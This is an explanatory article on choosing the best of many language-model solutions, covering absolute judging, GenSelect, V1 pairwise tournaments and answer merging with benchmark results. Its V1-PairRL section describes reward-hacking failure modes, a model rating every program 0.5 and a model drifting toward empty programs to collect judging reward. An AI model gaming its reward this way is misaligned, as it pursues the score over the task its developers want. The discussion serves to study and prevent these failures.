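The study's most striking success didn't involve any comparison. Problem 11 of the AIME exam asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy a + b + c = 300 and

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

With the sum fixed at 300, the second condition reduces to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100. The other two must then add up to 200, and there are 201 ways to do this. The 100 can be in any of three positions, which gives 603 triples, but this counts (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 603 − 2 = 601.

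Only one of Gemini's 200 candidates got there. The six highest-scoring answers were:

| Final answer | Candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (right) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

Majority voting would return 1, but the selector returned the correct answer, 601, which had 49 yes verdicts out of 50. The runner-up was 22 points behind, outside the five-point margin that triggers a comparison, so the selector used only the absolute scores.

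A careful judge could probably have refuted the wrong answers easily. The answer 1 corresponds to the triple (100, 100, 100), the answer 6 to the six orderings of 0, 100 and 200, and the answer 7 to both together. One more valid triple, such as (50, 100, 150), disproves all three answers. The judge could have found such a triple without seeing a rival solution, yet 38 of 50 verdicts accepted the answer 6.

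### Implicit scaling

Zhao and colleagues found that a judge selected answers more accurately as the number of candidates grew, even though each additional wrong candidate is another chance to fool it. They looked only at questions with at least one correct candidate and kept the number of verdicts per candidate at 50. They also left out questions that voting already answered correctly and those on which nearly all candidates were right or nearly all were wrong. They call the effect implicit scaling, because accuracy rises without more verdicts per candidate.

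They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some skip a difficult step or contain a harmless mistake, so a careful judge may reject them. A larger batch is more likely to include a correct solution that is also well written.

Suppose that 10% of candidates are right, that a fifth of those are clear enough to score above 0.95, and that no other candidate scores that high. Among ten candidates, the chance of at least one being right is 65%, but the chance of at least one being both right and clear is only 18%. A judge that succeeds only when there is a clear candidate would choose correctly on 28% of the questions that have a right candidate. With 200 candidates, it would choose correctly on 98% of them.

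This example depends on the assumption about wrong candidates. If one wrong solution in a thousand scored 0.99, a large enough batch would nearly always contain one, and accuracy would fall again. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) warns of this danger for verifiers that output only a score, and the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues began to lose accuracy beyond 400 candidates. More candidates therefore help only if the best right solution improves faster than the most convincing wrong one. With Gemini's 50 long verdicts, the best right solution did improve faster, at least up to 200 candidates.

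Zhao and colleagues also describe showing a judge rival solutions as an instance of implicit scaling, but these experiments did not test that because they left out the comparison stage. The results apply to absolute judging, though they are a reason to sample more candidates whichever format the judge uses.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

A judge can learn something from a rival answer without reading its steps. Suppose a judge reads two solutions separately and gives each an 80% chance of being right, but their final answers differ. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that both solutions are right would be 0.64. The differing answers rule that case out, so the other three cases have a total probability of 0.36, and dividing each one's probability by 0.36 gives its new probability.

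| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |
| Only the first right | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Only the second right | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Neither right | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.11 |

Each answer drops from 80% to 44%, and there is an 11% chance that both are wrong. For n different answers, write oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for the odds that the judge gives answer i. Then

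P(answer i is right) = oᵢ / (1 + o₁ + … + oₙ),

where the 1 stands for the case in which none is right. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and 4/(1 + 4 + 4) = 4/9, or 44%. If one treats the scores on the AIME problem as probabilities, which is generous, the formula lowers 601 from 98% to about 85% and the answer 6 from 76% to about 6%.

The formula never changes the order of the answers, because they all share the same denominator. So mutual exclusion cannot improve which candidate best-of-N picks when each answer has one score, but it can be used to decide when to abstain. A developer who accepts any answer above 70% would return one of the two 80% answers before the correction, but should abstain after it. To break the tie, the judge needs new evidence from the solutions themselves.

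An absolute judge can use this rule too, since it needs only the judge's scores and the final answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) applies a similar correction to a single answer. The model generates competing answers, then divides its confidence in the original by its total confidence across the competitors whenever that total is more than 1. The paper warns that the generated answers are not guaranteed to be mutually exclusive.

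The rule fails when a problem has several valid answers. Two different programs or proofs can both be correct. Even in arithmetic, a system that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers would wrongly lower its confidence in both.

Two candidates with the same final answer are either both right or both wrong. If each is judged 80% likely to be right, multiplying gives 0.64 for both being right and 0.04 for both being wrong, so the shared answer is 94% likely to be right. *Heimdall* (2025) uses agreement in a similar way, pooling verdicts by final answer and penalizing answers with few verdicts. This did better than scoring every solution separately when each solution had only a few verdicts. But 94% is too high if both candidates made the same mistake, as many of the 124 that answered 1 probably did.

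Different final answers can also rest on a shared error, such as the same misreading of the question, and then the judgements are no longer independent. Suppose the judge still gives each answer an 80% chance of being right, but the chance that both are right is 0.70 instead of the 0.64 expected under independence. There is then a 0.10 chance that only the first is right, a 0.10 chance that only the second is, and a 0.10 chance that neither is. Because the answers conflict, they can't both be right, which leaves each of these three cases with a chance of one in three. In the extreme case, the judge accepts both solutions because of one assumption they share, so its verdicts are either both right or both wrong. Since the answers can't both be right, both must then be wrong.

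## GenSelect: many solutions compared in one prompt

The selector in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* compares solutions side by side only when a few finalists are nearly tied. GenSelect compares them from the start, without first judging each one alone. It gives up to 16 solutions at once to a reasoning model, which thinks at length before selecting one as the best.

NVIDIA researchers developed GenSelect while preparing for AIMO-2, a contest that gave each entry five hours on four L4 processors to solve 50 olympiad-style problems. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) presents GenSelect as one of the three parts of the team's recipe. The winning entry, which solved 34 problems, did not use it because the time limit was too strict and the submitted model had no GenSelect training. The evidence for the method comes from separate benchmark tests.

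### Summaries in place of full solutions

The July 2025 paper *GenSelect* prompts the model to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions between them and eliminate those with clear errors. The model then checks the remaining solutions in detail and outputs the number of the one it selects. The prompt gives no option to reject them all. Some of the criteria for the last comparison, such as the sophistication of the method, have little to do with whether an answer is right.

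Sixteen full solutions would not fit in the prompt. One of Moshkov and colleagues' models wrote about 11,200 tokens per contest problem, so 16 solutions would take roughly 180,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, the open Alibaba model that often served as the selector, could handle only 40,960 tokens, including its own response.

Reasoning models end with a short summary of their solution, but DeepSeek-R1's summaries sometimes gave only the final answer, so a judge had no reasoning to compare. Moshkov and colleagues therefore had another model write four new summaries of each solution, each at most 2,048 tokens long. They discarded any summary whose final answer differed from the original and kept the longest of the rest. Sixteen summaries take up to 32,768 tokens, which leaves QwQ about 8,000 for reasoning.

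Early tests for the July paper found no significant benefit from showing the full reasoning instead of a summary. But the filter checks only the final answer, so the summarizing model could leave out or tidy up the step that went wrong.

### Training groups that always contain a right answer

To train their own selectors, Moshkov and colleagues built eight groups of solutions for each problem. Each group contained 2 to 16 randomly drawn solutions, at least one of them correct and at least one incorrect. QwQ-32B made a million selections from these groups, and the researchers kept the roughly 565,000 in which it chose a correct solution.

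QwQ's reasoning when comparing a group of solutions could be as long as a solution itself, so GenSelect's selectors were trained to write only a summary of the comparison. This lowered accuracy by 1–2% and capped the output at 2,048 tokens, or an average of at most 128 tokens per solution in a full group.

Groups with only right solutions would teach a selector nothing, since any choice is correct. Leaving out groups with only wrong solutions matters more, because the model never practises recognizing that no solution is right. It may also learn to refute all but one solution and accept the one left without checking it, since in training that one is always right. When every candidate is wrong, a model with this habit would select whichever solution is hardest to refute. Adding all-wrong groups to the training data would not be enough to fix this, because the selector, unlike PairJudge RM,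 cannot answer "none".

### Accuracy with more candidates

The July paper tested GenSelect on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and then selected among them. Majority voting solved 68.4% of the problems, having QwQ judge each solution alone solved 69.1%, and GenSelect solved 72.1%. Running GenSelect eight times and taking a vote raised this to 73.4%.

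Pass@64 was 85.2%, so none of the 64 sampled solutions was correct on the other 14.8% of problems. GenSelect still returned an answer for these problems, and they account for more than half of its wrong answers.

Since 64 summaries do not fit in one prompt, GenSelect used a knockout that picked a winner from each of four groups of 16, then chose among the four winners. This takes five calls, while a knockout between pairs takes 63. In one run, the model reads 68 summaries, only slightly more than an absolute judge that reads each solution once. GenSelect's three-point lead over absolute judging therefore does not come from extra reading.

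The generations used for selection could instead produce more solutions. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved when the same number of generations is used in two ways: all for solutions, followed by a majority vote, or half for solutions and half for GenSelect runs.

| Generations per problem | DeepSeek-R1-0528, vote | DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect | QwQ-32B, vote | QwQ-32B, GenSelect |
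|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 16 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| 32 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 68.0 | 71.9 |

GenSelect usually outperformed the other methods, but its gains leveled off with more candidates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.1% with 64 candidates and 32 selection runs, the same as with 16 candidates.

Moshkov and colleagues had earlier found that GenSelect became unstable beyond 32 candidates. They attribute this to the prompt no longer holding every solution, but the prompt was limited to 16, so that was already true at 32. Their way of combining groups may be part of the problem. They drew eight random groups of 16, selected one solution from each, and took a vote over the selections. If only one of 64 solutions is right, it appears in about a quarter of the groups, so even a perfect selector gives it only around two of the eight votes. In a knockout, every solution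 enters a first-round group, so a perfect selector would carry the right one through to the end.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) later applied the method to proofs, combining GenSelect tournaments with absolute judging. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad chose its final proofs by absolute scores alone (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026).

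### What a large group makes harder

QwQ's accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% when it selected from groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 solutions. Larger groups needed fewer calls but did not improve accuracy.

Smaller models seem to do less well with large groups. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, far more than a model can compare properly in one response, although grouping them by final answer reduces the work. *SWE-Manager* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose among proposals for changing software. The model nearly matched GPT-5 with two or three proposals but fell behind with four or five. The longer input and extra comparisons probably both hurt performance, but the training data also contained few groups that large. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on groups of five solutions,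 and accuracy fell with larger groups, such as 20.

The order of the list matters too. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 options, with the right answers spread evenly along them. As the lists grew, the models chose options closer to the front. Reversing the index numbers suggested that the cause was the order of the options rather than a preference for low numbers.

In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose among the same eight database queries in two different orders. It picked the same query both times in only 19.0% of cases, compared with 12.6% for random choice. Roughly two-thirds of the queries appear to have been right, which makes the inconsistency less worrying, since switching between two right queries does no harm. The usual remedy is to shuffle the list, select several times and take a vote, as the July paper did in its final tests.

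### Training a small model to select

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, to select correct solutions. They took 37,000 math problems that the model solved less than half the time and built groups of 2 to 16 of its own solutions. Each group had at least one correct solution, and at most half were correct. The model earned a reward for choosing a correct solution and zero otherwise, so it would have learned nothing from a group with only wrong ones.

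They trained a second selector on programming problems, using unit tests to label the candidates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each selector chose among eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
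| Majority voting | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | not applicable |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on math | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Pass@8 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

Before training, the small model selected little better than chance. After training on math, it selected nearly as well as a model almost five times its size. The trained model beat majority voting by 11 points on HMMT, but by only one or two points on each AIME exam, or about half a problem out of 30. It also beat voting when selecting among candidates from the stronger Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by one or two points on AIME and five or six on HMMT.

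A good selector would be most useful for code, where simple voting does not work because two correct programs rarely match. But the code-trained selector scored only two points higher than the untrained one. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that unit tests can pass a buggy program, which makes the reward less reliable, and that a judge of programs has more to check, including edge cases and running time.

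### Choosing a solution or writing a new one

A selector can never beat pass@N, but synthesis or aggregation, in which a model reads the candidates and writes a new solution, can in principle. Toshniwal and colleagues chose selection partly because training takes fewer resources when they can label every candidate in advance, whereas each newly written solution needs its own check. They also cite Qi and colleagues' finding that merged answers often just copy one of the candidates.

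In that experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model read five solutions and gave a final answer. On five math benchmarks, between 88% and 100% of its correct answers matched one of the candidates. Most of the others only seemed new because the software had failed to extract an answer properly. However, the prompt had asked the model to identify one correct answer among the candidates, so copying was expected.

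Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested merging more fairly in *The Majority is not always right*. They told the model in the prompt that "any, all, or none" of the solutions may be correct, and asked it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on this task with reinforcement learning. Given eight candidates from the same base model, it beat majority voting by 2.8 points on AIME 2024, 4.1 on AIME 2025 and 5.4 on HMMT 2025. The trained selector beat majority voting on the same benchmarks by 1.7, 1.6 and 11.3 points. The two papers used different samples of candidates, and neither approach is clearly ahead.

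In one of their examples, the merging model read eight wrong solutions and still gave the correct answer, 510. It might have combined their useful parts or solved the problem by itself. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this by giving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model the same problems with and without four candidates to read. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

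| Right candidates among the four | Merging | Fresh attempt | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When every candidate was wrong, the model did better without them, possibly because seeing candidates led it to do less work of its own. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average with candidates and 8,300 without. When two or more candidates were right, merging did no better than a vote, which needs no further generation. Merging seems most useful when only one candidate is right, since a vote usually misses it, but even then its lead over a fresh attempt may have been due to chance. The model had no training in merging, and the test used only 60 problems.

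The model could combine partial results. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong candidate. The model solved 77% of these problems with the candidates and none without them. Wrong solutions to real contest problems may rarely be this easy to combine.

Training on groups with no right solution has helped only a little so far. *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included such groups in training, and its 7-billion-parameter model then found the right answer in 5.9% of them. A selector would score zero on these groups, but a fresh attempt might do as well as the trained model or better. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B eight wrong solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning to merge solutions solved 15.8%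 of the problems, while the ordinary model, thinking from scratch, solved 71.7%.

The case for merging is stronger when an answer can be partly right. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that merging beat selection on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. One answer may include a warning that another leaves out, and a merged answer can keep the useful parts of both.

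## V1: a model that compares its own solutions

Majority voting does not work for programs, and GenSelect's small selector gained little from training on them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses self-verification for programs, in which one model both writes the candidates and judges them. The paper introduces V1-Infer, a tournament that needs no training, and V1-PairRL, which trains one model to write programs and compare them. It was released in March 2026 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

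### Twelve programs with full marks

Singh and colleagues argue that a model scores solutions badly in isolation because it has nothing to compare them with. They cite the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores have no fixed zero point. The missing zero point doesn't explain poor choices within one problem, though, since adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

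The V1 paper's better evidence is score saturation, where a judge gives so many candidates the top mark that its scores can't separate them. In one example, a program has to assign each group the first number in a list that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, four of them correct. When it rated each program alone, it gave 10 out of 10 to three correct programs and nine wrong ones, and only 3 to the fourth correct program. A random pick from the 12 top-rated programs would be correct a quarter of the time, the same as a random pick from all 16, so the scores didn't help in choosing a winner.

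The program that came first in the tie checks every number against every group, which works on small inputs but runs out of time on large ones. With 100,000 groups and 100,000 numbers, it could need 10 billion checks. A correct program stores the position of each number and finds the divisors of each group's size by trying values up to the square root of that size, which takes about 316 steps for a size of 100,000. Each method looks right on its own, but the second is obviously much faster when the two are compared. V1-Infer ranked a correct program first.

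In the other main example, only one of the 16 programs was correct. The input is a string such as 0100, in which each 1 is an active section. A program may make one trade, which clears a block of 1s that has 0s on both sides and then fills a block of 0s that has 1s on both sides. An extra 1 at each end of the string counts as a neighbor but not toward the total. Clearing the single 1 in 0100 leaves four 0s between the two extra 1s, so filling them gives four active sections. Judging each program alone, the model gave 10 to one that mishandles the ends and 8 to the correct one, so the problem was the order of the scores, not saturation. In V1-Infer, the correct program won all its comparisons.

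Comparison can fail on the same kind of task. One problem asks for the largest number that appears in exactly one window of a given length. All 16 programs scored 10 when judged alone, and the tie-breaking rule happened to pick the only correct one, which was first in the list. V1-Infer ranked that program last and picked one that counts every appearance of a number instead of every window that contains it. For the list [3, 3] and a window of length two, the answer is 3, but this program counts 3 twice and returns −1.

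Saturation also affects much stronger models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate chat answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4%. When the absolute scores tied but the comparison did not, the comparison picked the better answer about four times in five. But comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring each answer alone when Landesberg counted tokens strictly and had models choose among four answers.

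A model may also overrate its own solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models of the same family. Pairwise judging could cancel some of this bias, because both solutions come from the same model and the bias would raise both ratings. It can't help when the model makes the same mistake in both solutions and again when judging them.

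### From ratings to a ranking

Comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 calls. V1-Infer makes 16, 32 or 48, which Singh and colleagues call budgets of 1×, 2× and 3×. In each call, the model reads two solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates both from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie.

A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If the ratings are r_i and r_j, the comparison has the weight

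w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ),

where 9 is the largest possible gap and τ is a floor of 0.1. A one-point gap already gives a weight of 0.11, so with whole-number ratings the floor applies only to ties. Each candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij,

where v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose a candidate wins one comparison 9–4 and loses another 5–6. The win has a weight of 5/9 and the loss 1/9, so the score is (5/9) / (6/9) = 0.83. An ordinary win rate would be 0.50. If the candidate then ties a third comparison, the score falls to 0.79.

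The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, not how high they are. A wrong program that beats other wrong programs 3–1 every time scores a perfect 1.00, just like a correct program that always wins 10–2. You therefore can't tell from the score whether the winner is correct. You might be able to tell from the ratings, so a developer who wants the system to abstain could check them before returning the winner.

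V1-Infer chooses the pairs as follows:

1. Pair the candidates at random, so that each has one opponent.
2. Give every candidate a second opponent, choosing the available one with the closest score.
3. Sort the candidates by score. Going down the list, pair each with the closest-scoring free candidate among the next eight, preferring a new opponent when the gaps are equal.
4. Update the scores and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest score.

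Steps 1 and 2 guarantee each candidate a minimum number of comparisons, so that no candidate's rank depends on just one. For 16 candidates, they take about 16 calls, which is the whole 1× budget, so step 3 runs only with larger budgets. It follows the Swiss system used in chess, where players with similar results meet and nobody drops out. This is meant to avoid using calls on a match between the best and worst candidates, whose result is easy to predict.

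V1-Infer eliminates no candidates, so a correct program can lose a comparison and still finish first, which is impossible in PairJudge RM's knockout. This advantage may matter less than it seems. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) used single-elimination tournaments for contest math, chess and general knowledge, and found that eliminating a strong candidate early was rarely a problem. However, it judged each match more carefully than V1-Infer, which makes one call per comparison. Several verifiers voted on each match, each judging a different aspect of the solutions and reading the pair in both orders, because language models often favor one position.

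### The gains over absolute judging

In the main tests, the absolute judge rated each candidate once on the same 1–10 scale. The table shows how much more V1-Infer solved when both methods selected from the same 16 candidates per problem, or eight for SWE-bench Lite. CodeContests is a set of competition programming problems, and the two versions of LiveCodeBench cover different periods.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain in points | Extra problems solved |
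|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (165 problems) | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 | 12 |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (279) | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 | 12 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (131) | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 6 |
| HMMT 2025 (30) | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 3 |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10.0 | 3 |
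| SWE-bench Lite (300) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 15 |

On CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1% with absolute judging and 73.3% with V1-Infer. This result is more convincing than the ten-point gains on the math contests because the programming results involve more problems. Each math gain amounts to three problems.

On SWE-bench Lite, V1-Infer fixed 33.3% of the bugs, compared with 28.3% for absolute judging and 26.3% for returning the first candidate. The judge saw only the bug report and the proposed code changes, not the rest of the code or any test results. In one case, users could not save a plot with a draggable legend. Absolute judging chose a patch to the legend's code, which did not solve the problem. V1-Infer chose a patch to the code that all draggable objects share, which did. In another case, V1-Infer rejected a short, correct fix in favor of a longer one that changed two files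 and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough in a direct comparison.

V1-Infer does more work than the absolute judge to achieve these gains. At the 3× budget, it makes 48 calls and reads each of 16 candidates about six times, while the absolute judge makes 16 calls and reads each candidate once. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave each method 64 model calls, including those that write programs. Absolute judging used 32 calls to write programs and 32 to rate them. V1-Infer used 16 to write programs and 48 to compare them. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, absolute judging solved about 33% of the programming problems on average and V1-Infer 45%.

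That is a large gap, but generating more candidates does not suit an absolute judge with saturated scores, because doubling the candidates may just double the number tied at 10. Generating 16 programs, rating each three times and averaging the ratings would also take 64 calls, and might break many of the ties. The number of calls is also only a rough measure of compute, since a pairwise judge reads two programs per call.

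Buvanesh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with the absolute judge at equal compute, letting the judge repeat its ratings. On the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems, with 128 candidates each, the two methods had about the same peak accuracy. Much of V1-Infer's advantage on these problems may therefore come from reading each program more often, although a pool of 128 candidates is also a different test from a pool of 16.

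### Close rivals or random pairs

Singh and colleagues tested the Swiss pairing by replacing it with random pairs. On LiveCodeBench v6 with GPT-OSS-20B and the 3× budget, V1-Infer solved 76.3% of the problems and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems. They later reported a gap of 6.1 points, or eight problems, in their conference slides, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Buvanesh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that random pairing does better for the same money. They looked at pairs of one right and one wrong candidate and estimated p, the chance that a method ranks the wrong one higher. They then split this chance into two parts:

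p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. If p is 0.5, each part is 0.25. The method orders the pair at random, and more comparisons may settle the order. If p is 0.9, squared bias is 0.81 and variance is 0.09. The method gets the pair wrong nine times in ten, and repeating it will not help.

V1-Infer had more variance than random grouping with the same amount of compute, probably because close rivals are hard to tell apart and the winner changes from run to run. But its bias on LiveCodeBench v6 was lower, so it made fewer of the mistakes that repetition can't fix. The methods differ in scoring as well as in how they choose opponents, since the random method averages the ratings and V1-Infer counts weighted wins. Random pairs seem good enough when a developer can run many comparisons, and the evidence for Swiss pairing comes mostly from one test with 16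 candidates.

A third way to choose opponents is to compare every candidate with a few early leaders. Kwok and colleagues tested a tournament of this kind against V1-Infer on Terminal-Bench V2, with 20 attempts per task. Their tournament selected more accurately and needed fewer comparisons.

### Hard problems

V1-Infer raised accuracy most on hard programming problems. With 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B and the 3× budget, accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 40.2% to 63.9%. It rose by 15.4 points on medium problems and by 0.7 points on easy ones, which the model already solved almost every time.

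Singh and colleagues use LiveCodeBench's difficulty label "hard" without defining it. The label describes the problem, whereas the difficulty groups in the PairJudge RM study depended on how many candidates were wrong. A hard problem may therefore have ten correct programs among its 16 candidates, or none.

The 40.2% baseline is pass@1, so the 23.7-point rise measures the benefit of writing 16 programs and selecting one. An absolute judge would have achieved some of that rise too. Over all 131 problems, V1-Infer beat absolute judging by 4.6 points.

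Selection can raise accuracy only on problems where some candidates are right and some are wrong. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for each of ten hard problems. On four problems, none of the programs are correct, and on each of the other six, 11 are correct. The model's pass@1 is about 41%. A perfect selector would raise it to 60%, but no number of comparisons would solve the other four problems. V1-Infer selected a correct program on 63.9% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems, so at least that share had a correct candidate.

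Singh and colleagues also measured how often each method chose a correct program from batches that contained both correct and incorrect ones. This is a fairer measure of the selector because it excludes problems on which the choice makes no difference. V1-Infer beat absolute judging by 4.7 to 6.1 points.

### Selection against repeated merging

Singh and colleagues also compared V1-Infer with recursive self-aggregation, which Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. The method starts with a batch of solutions. The model combines random subsets of the batch, writing one improved solution from each subset. The new solutions replace the old batch, and the process repeats. The final answer is either a random solution from the last batch or the result of a vote.

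In this comparison, merging used a batch of 16 solutions and subsets of four, and ran for ten steps, counting the first batch. On LiveCodeBench v6 with GPT-OSS-20B, V1-Infer reached 76% with 48 comparisons, a higher score than merging reached at any step. The nine rounds of merging took 144 calls, each of which produced a complete new solution.

Merging's main weakness is that it can lose a correct answer. Singh and colleagues found that pass@N fell with every step. Suppose only one program in 16 is correct. Each subset of four has a one-in-four chance of including it, so on average four of the 16 subsets do, and the chance that none does is only about 1%. But each of those subsets also contains three wrong programs, and if the model follows them every time, the correct solution is lost when the new batch replaces the old one. Venkatraman and colleagues also expect variety to fall, but they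 expect the average solution to improve. V1-Infer leaves the candidates unchanged, so the correct one is still there after a mistaken choice.

This does not make selection better than merging in general, because merging can produce answers that were not among the originals. Venkatraman and colleagues used merging to raise Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

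Pairwise judging and merging also work together. On AIME 2025, Singh and colleagues ranked the 16 solutions by pairwise judging after every second round of merging, then drew the next subsets only from the best eight. Accuracy reached 90% early and then 93.3% (28 of 30 problems), in less time than merging alone needed for a similar result. Using absolute judging instead made progress slower than using no judging. A saturated judge would keep eight solutions almost at random, which reduces variety without improving quality. Buvanesh and colleagues got a similar benefit on programming problems, where ranking solutions in random groups improved merging by 11 points.

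### Training one model to write and compare

V1-PairRL trains a model to write solutions and judge them at the same time. Singh and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 24,000 programming problems with tests. For each problem, the model writes four programs and earns a reward of 1 for each that passes every test. It then judges pairs of these programs and earns a second reward based on its ratings. Group-relative training, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem, improves the model's program writing. The writing and judging objectives have equal weight.

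For a pair of programs A and B, the judging reward is

r = ½ Σ_{i ∈ {A,B}} 1(|v_i − y_i| ≤ 0.2) · (1 − |v_i − y_i|).

Here v_i is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 if it fails any. The first factor is 1 when the rating is within 0.2 of y_i and 0 otherwise. The next table shows the reward, with and without this threshold, when A is correct and B is wrong.

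| Rating of A | Rating of B | Reward with threshold | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the model puts the programs in the right order but gets no reward. This pairwise judge reads two programs together but learns from absolute labels, because its reward depends on whether it correctly calls each one right or wrong. PairJudge RM also combines pairwise input with absolute labels. Singh and colleagues present V1 as a case for relative judgment, but their training method never rewards relative judgment itself.

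The threshold is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the model rates every program 0.5. Without a threshold, a rating of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5, even though identical ratings don't help a developer choose between programs. A model can earn more by rating a program 1 if it is likely to be correct. If the chance is 70%, that rating earns 0.7 on average. But a model that can barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones gains little by moving away from 0.5, so the threshold removes the reward for that rating.

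The threshold doesn't make the ratings calibrated. For the program with a 70% chance of being correct, a rating of 1 still gets the highest expected reward, and a rating of 0.7 gets none. A model trained this way should learn to give extreme ratings even when it is unsure, so a developer should not read a rating of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct.

The other failure is the empty solution loop. If the training includes pairs of wrong programs, the model can drift toward writing empty or obviously broken programs, because it can easily and correctly rate them near 0. The judging reward goes up while the programs get worse. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training only on pairs with at least one correct program.

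Like GenSelect's training groups, the exclusion could teach the model to approve whatever it has not refuted. V1-Infer often has to compare two wrong programs. If four of 16 candidates are correct, 55% of possible pairs contain only wrong ones, and if one is correct, 87.5% do. The ranking might still be accurate, since a wrong program rated too highly can lose to a correct one later. If no candidate is correct, though, the winner could end up with excellent ratings.

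For comparison, Singh and colleagues trained V1-PointRL in the same way, except that it judges one program at a time. They also trained a model only to write programs, using eight programs per problem to match V1-PairRL's training budget of four programs and four judgments. The table shows V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points. Methods that select among candidates choose from 16.

| Compared with | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
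|---|---|---|---|
| V1-PointRL, using absolute scores to select | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
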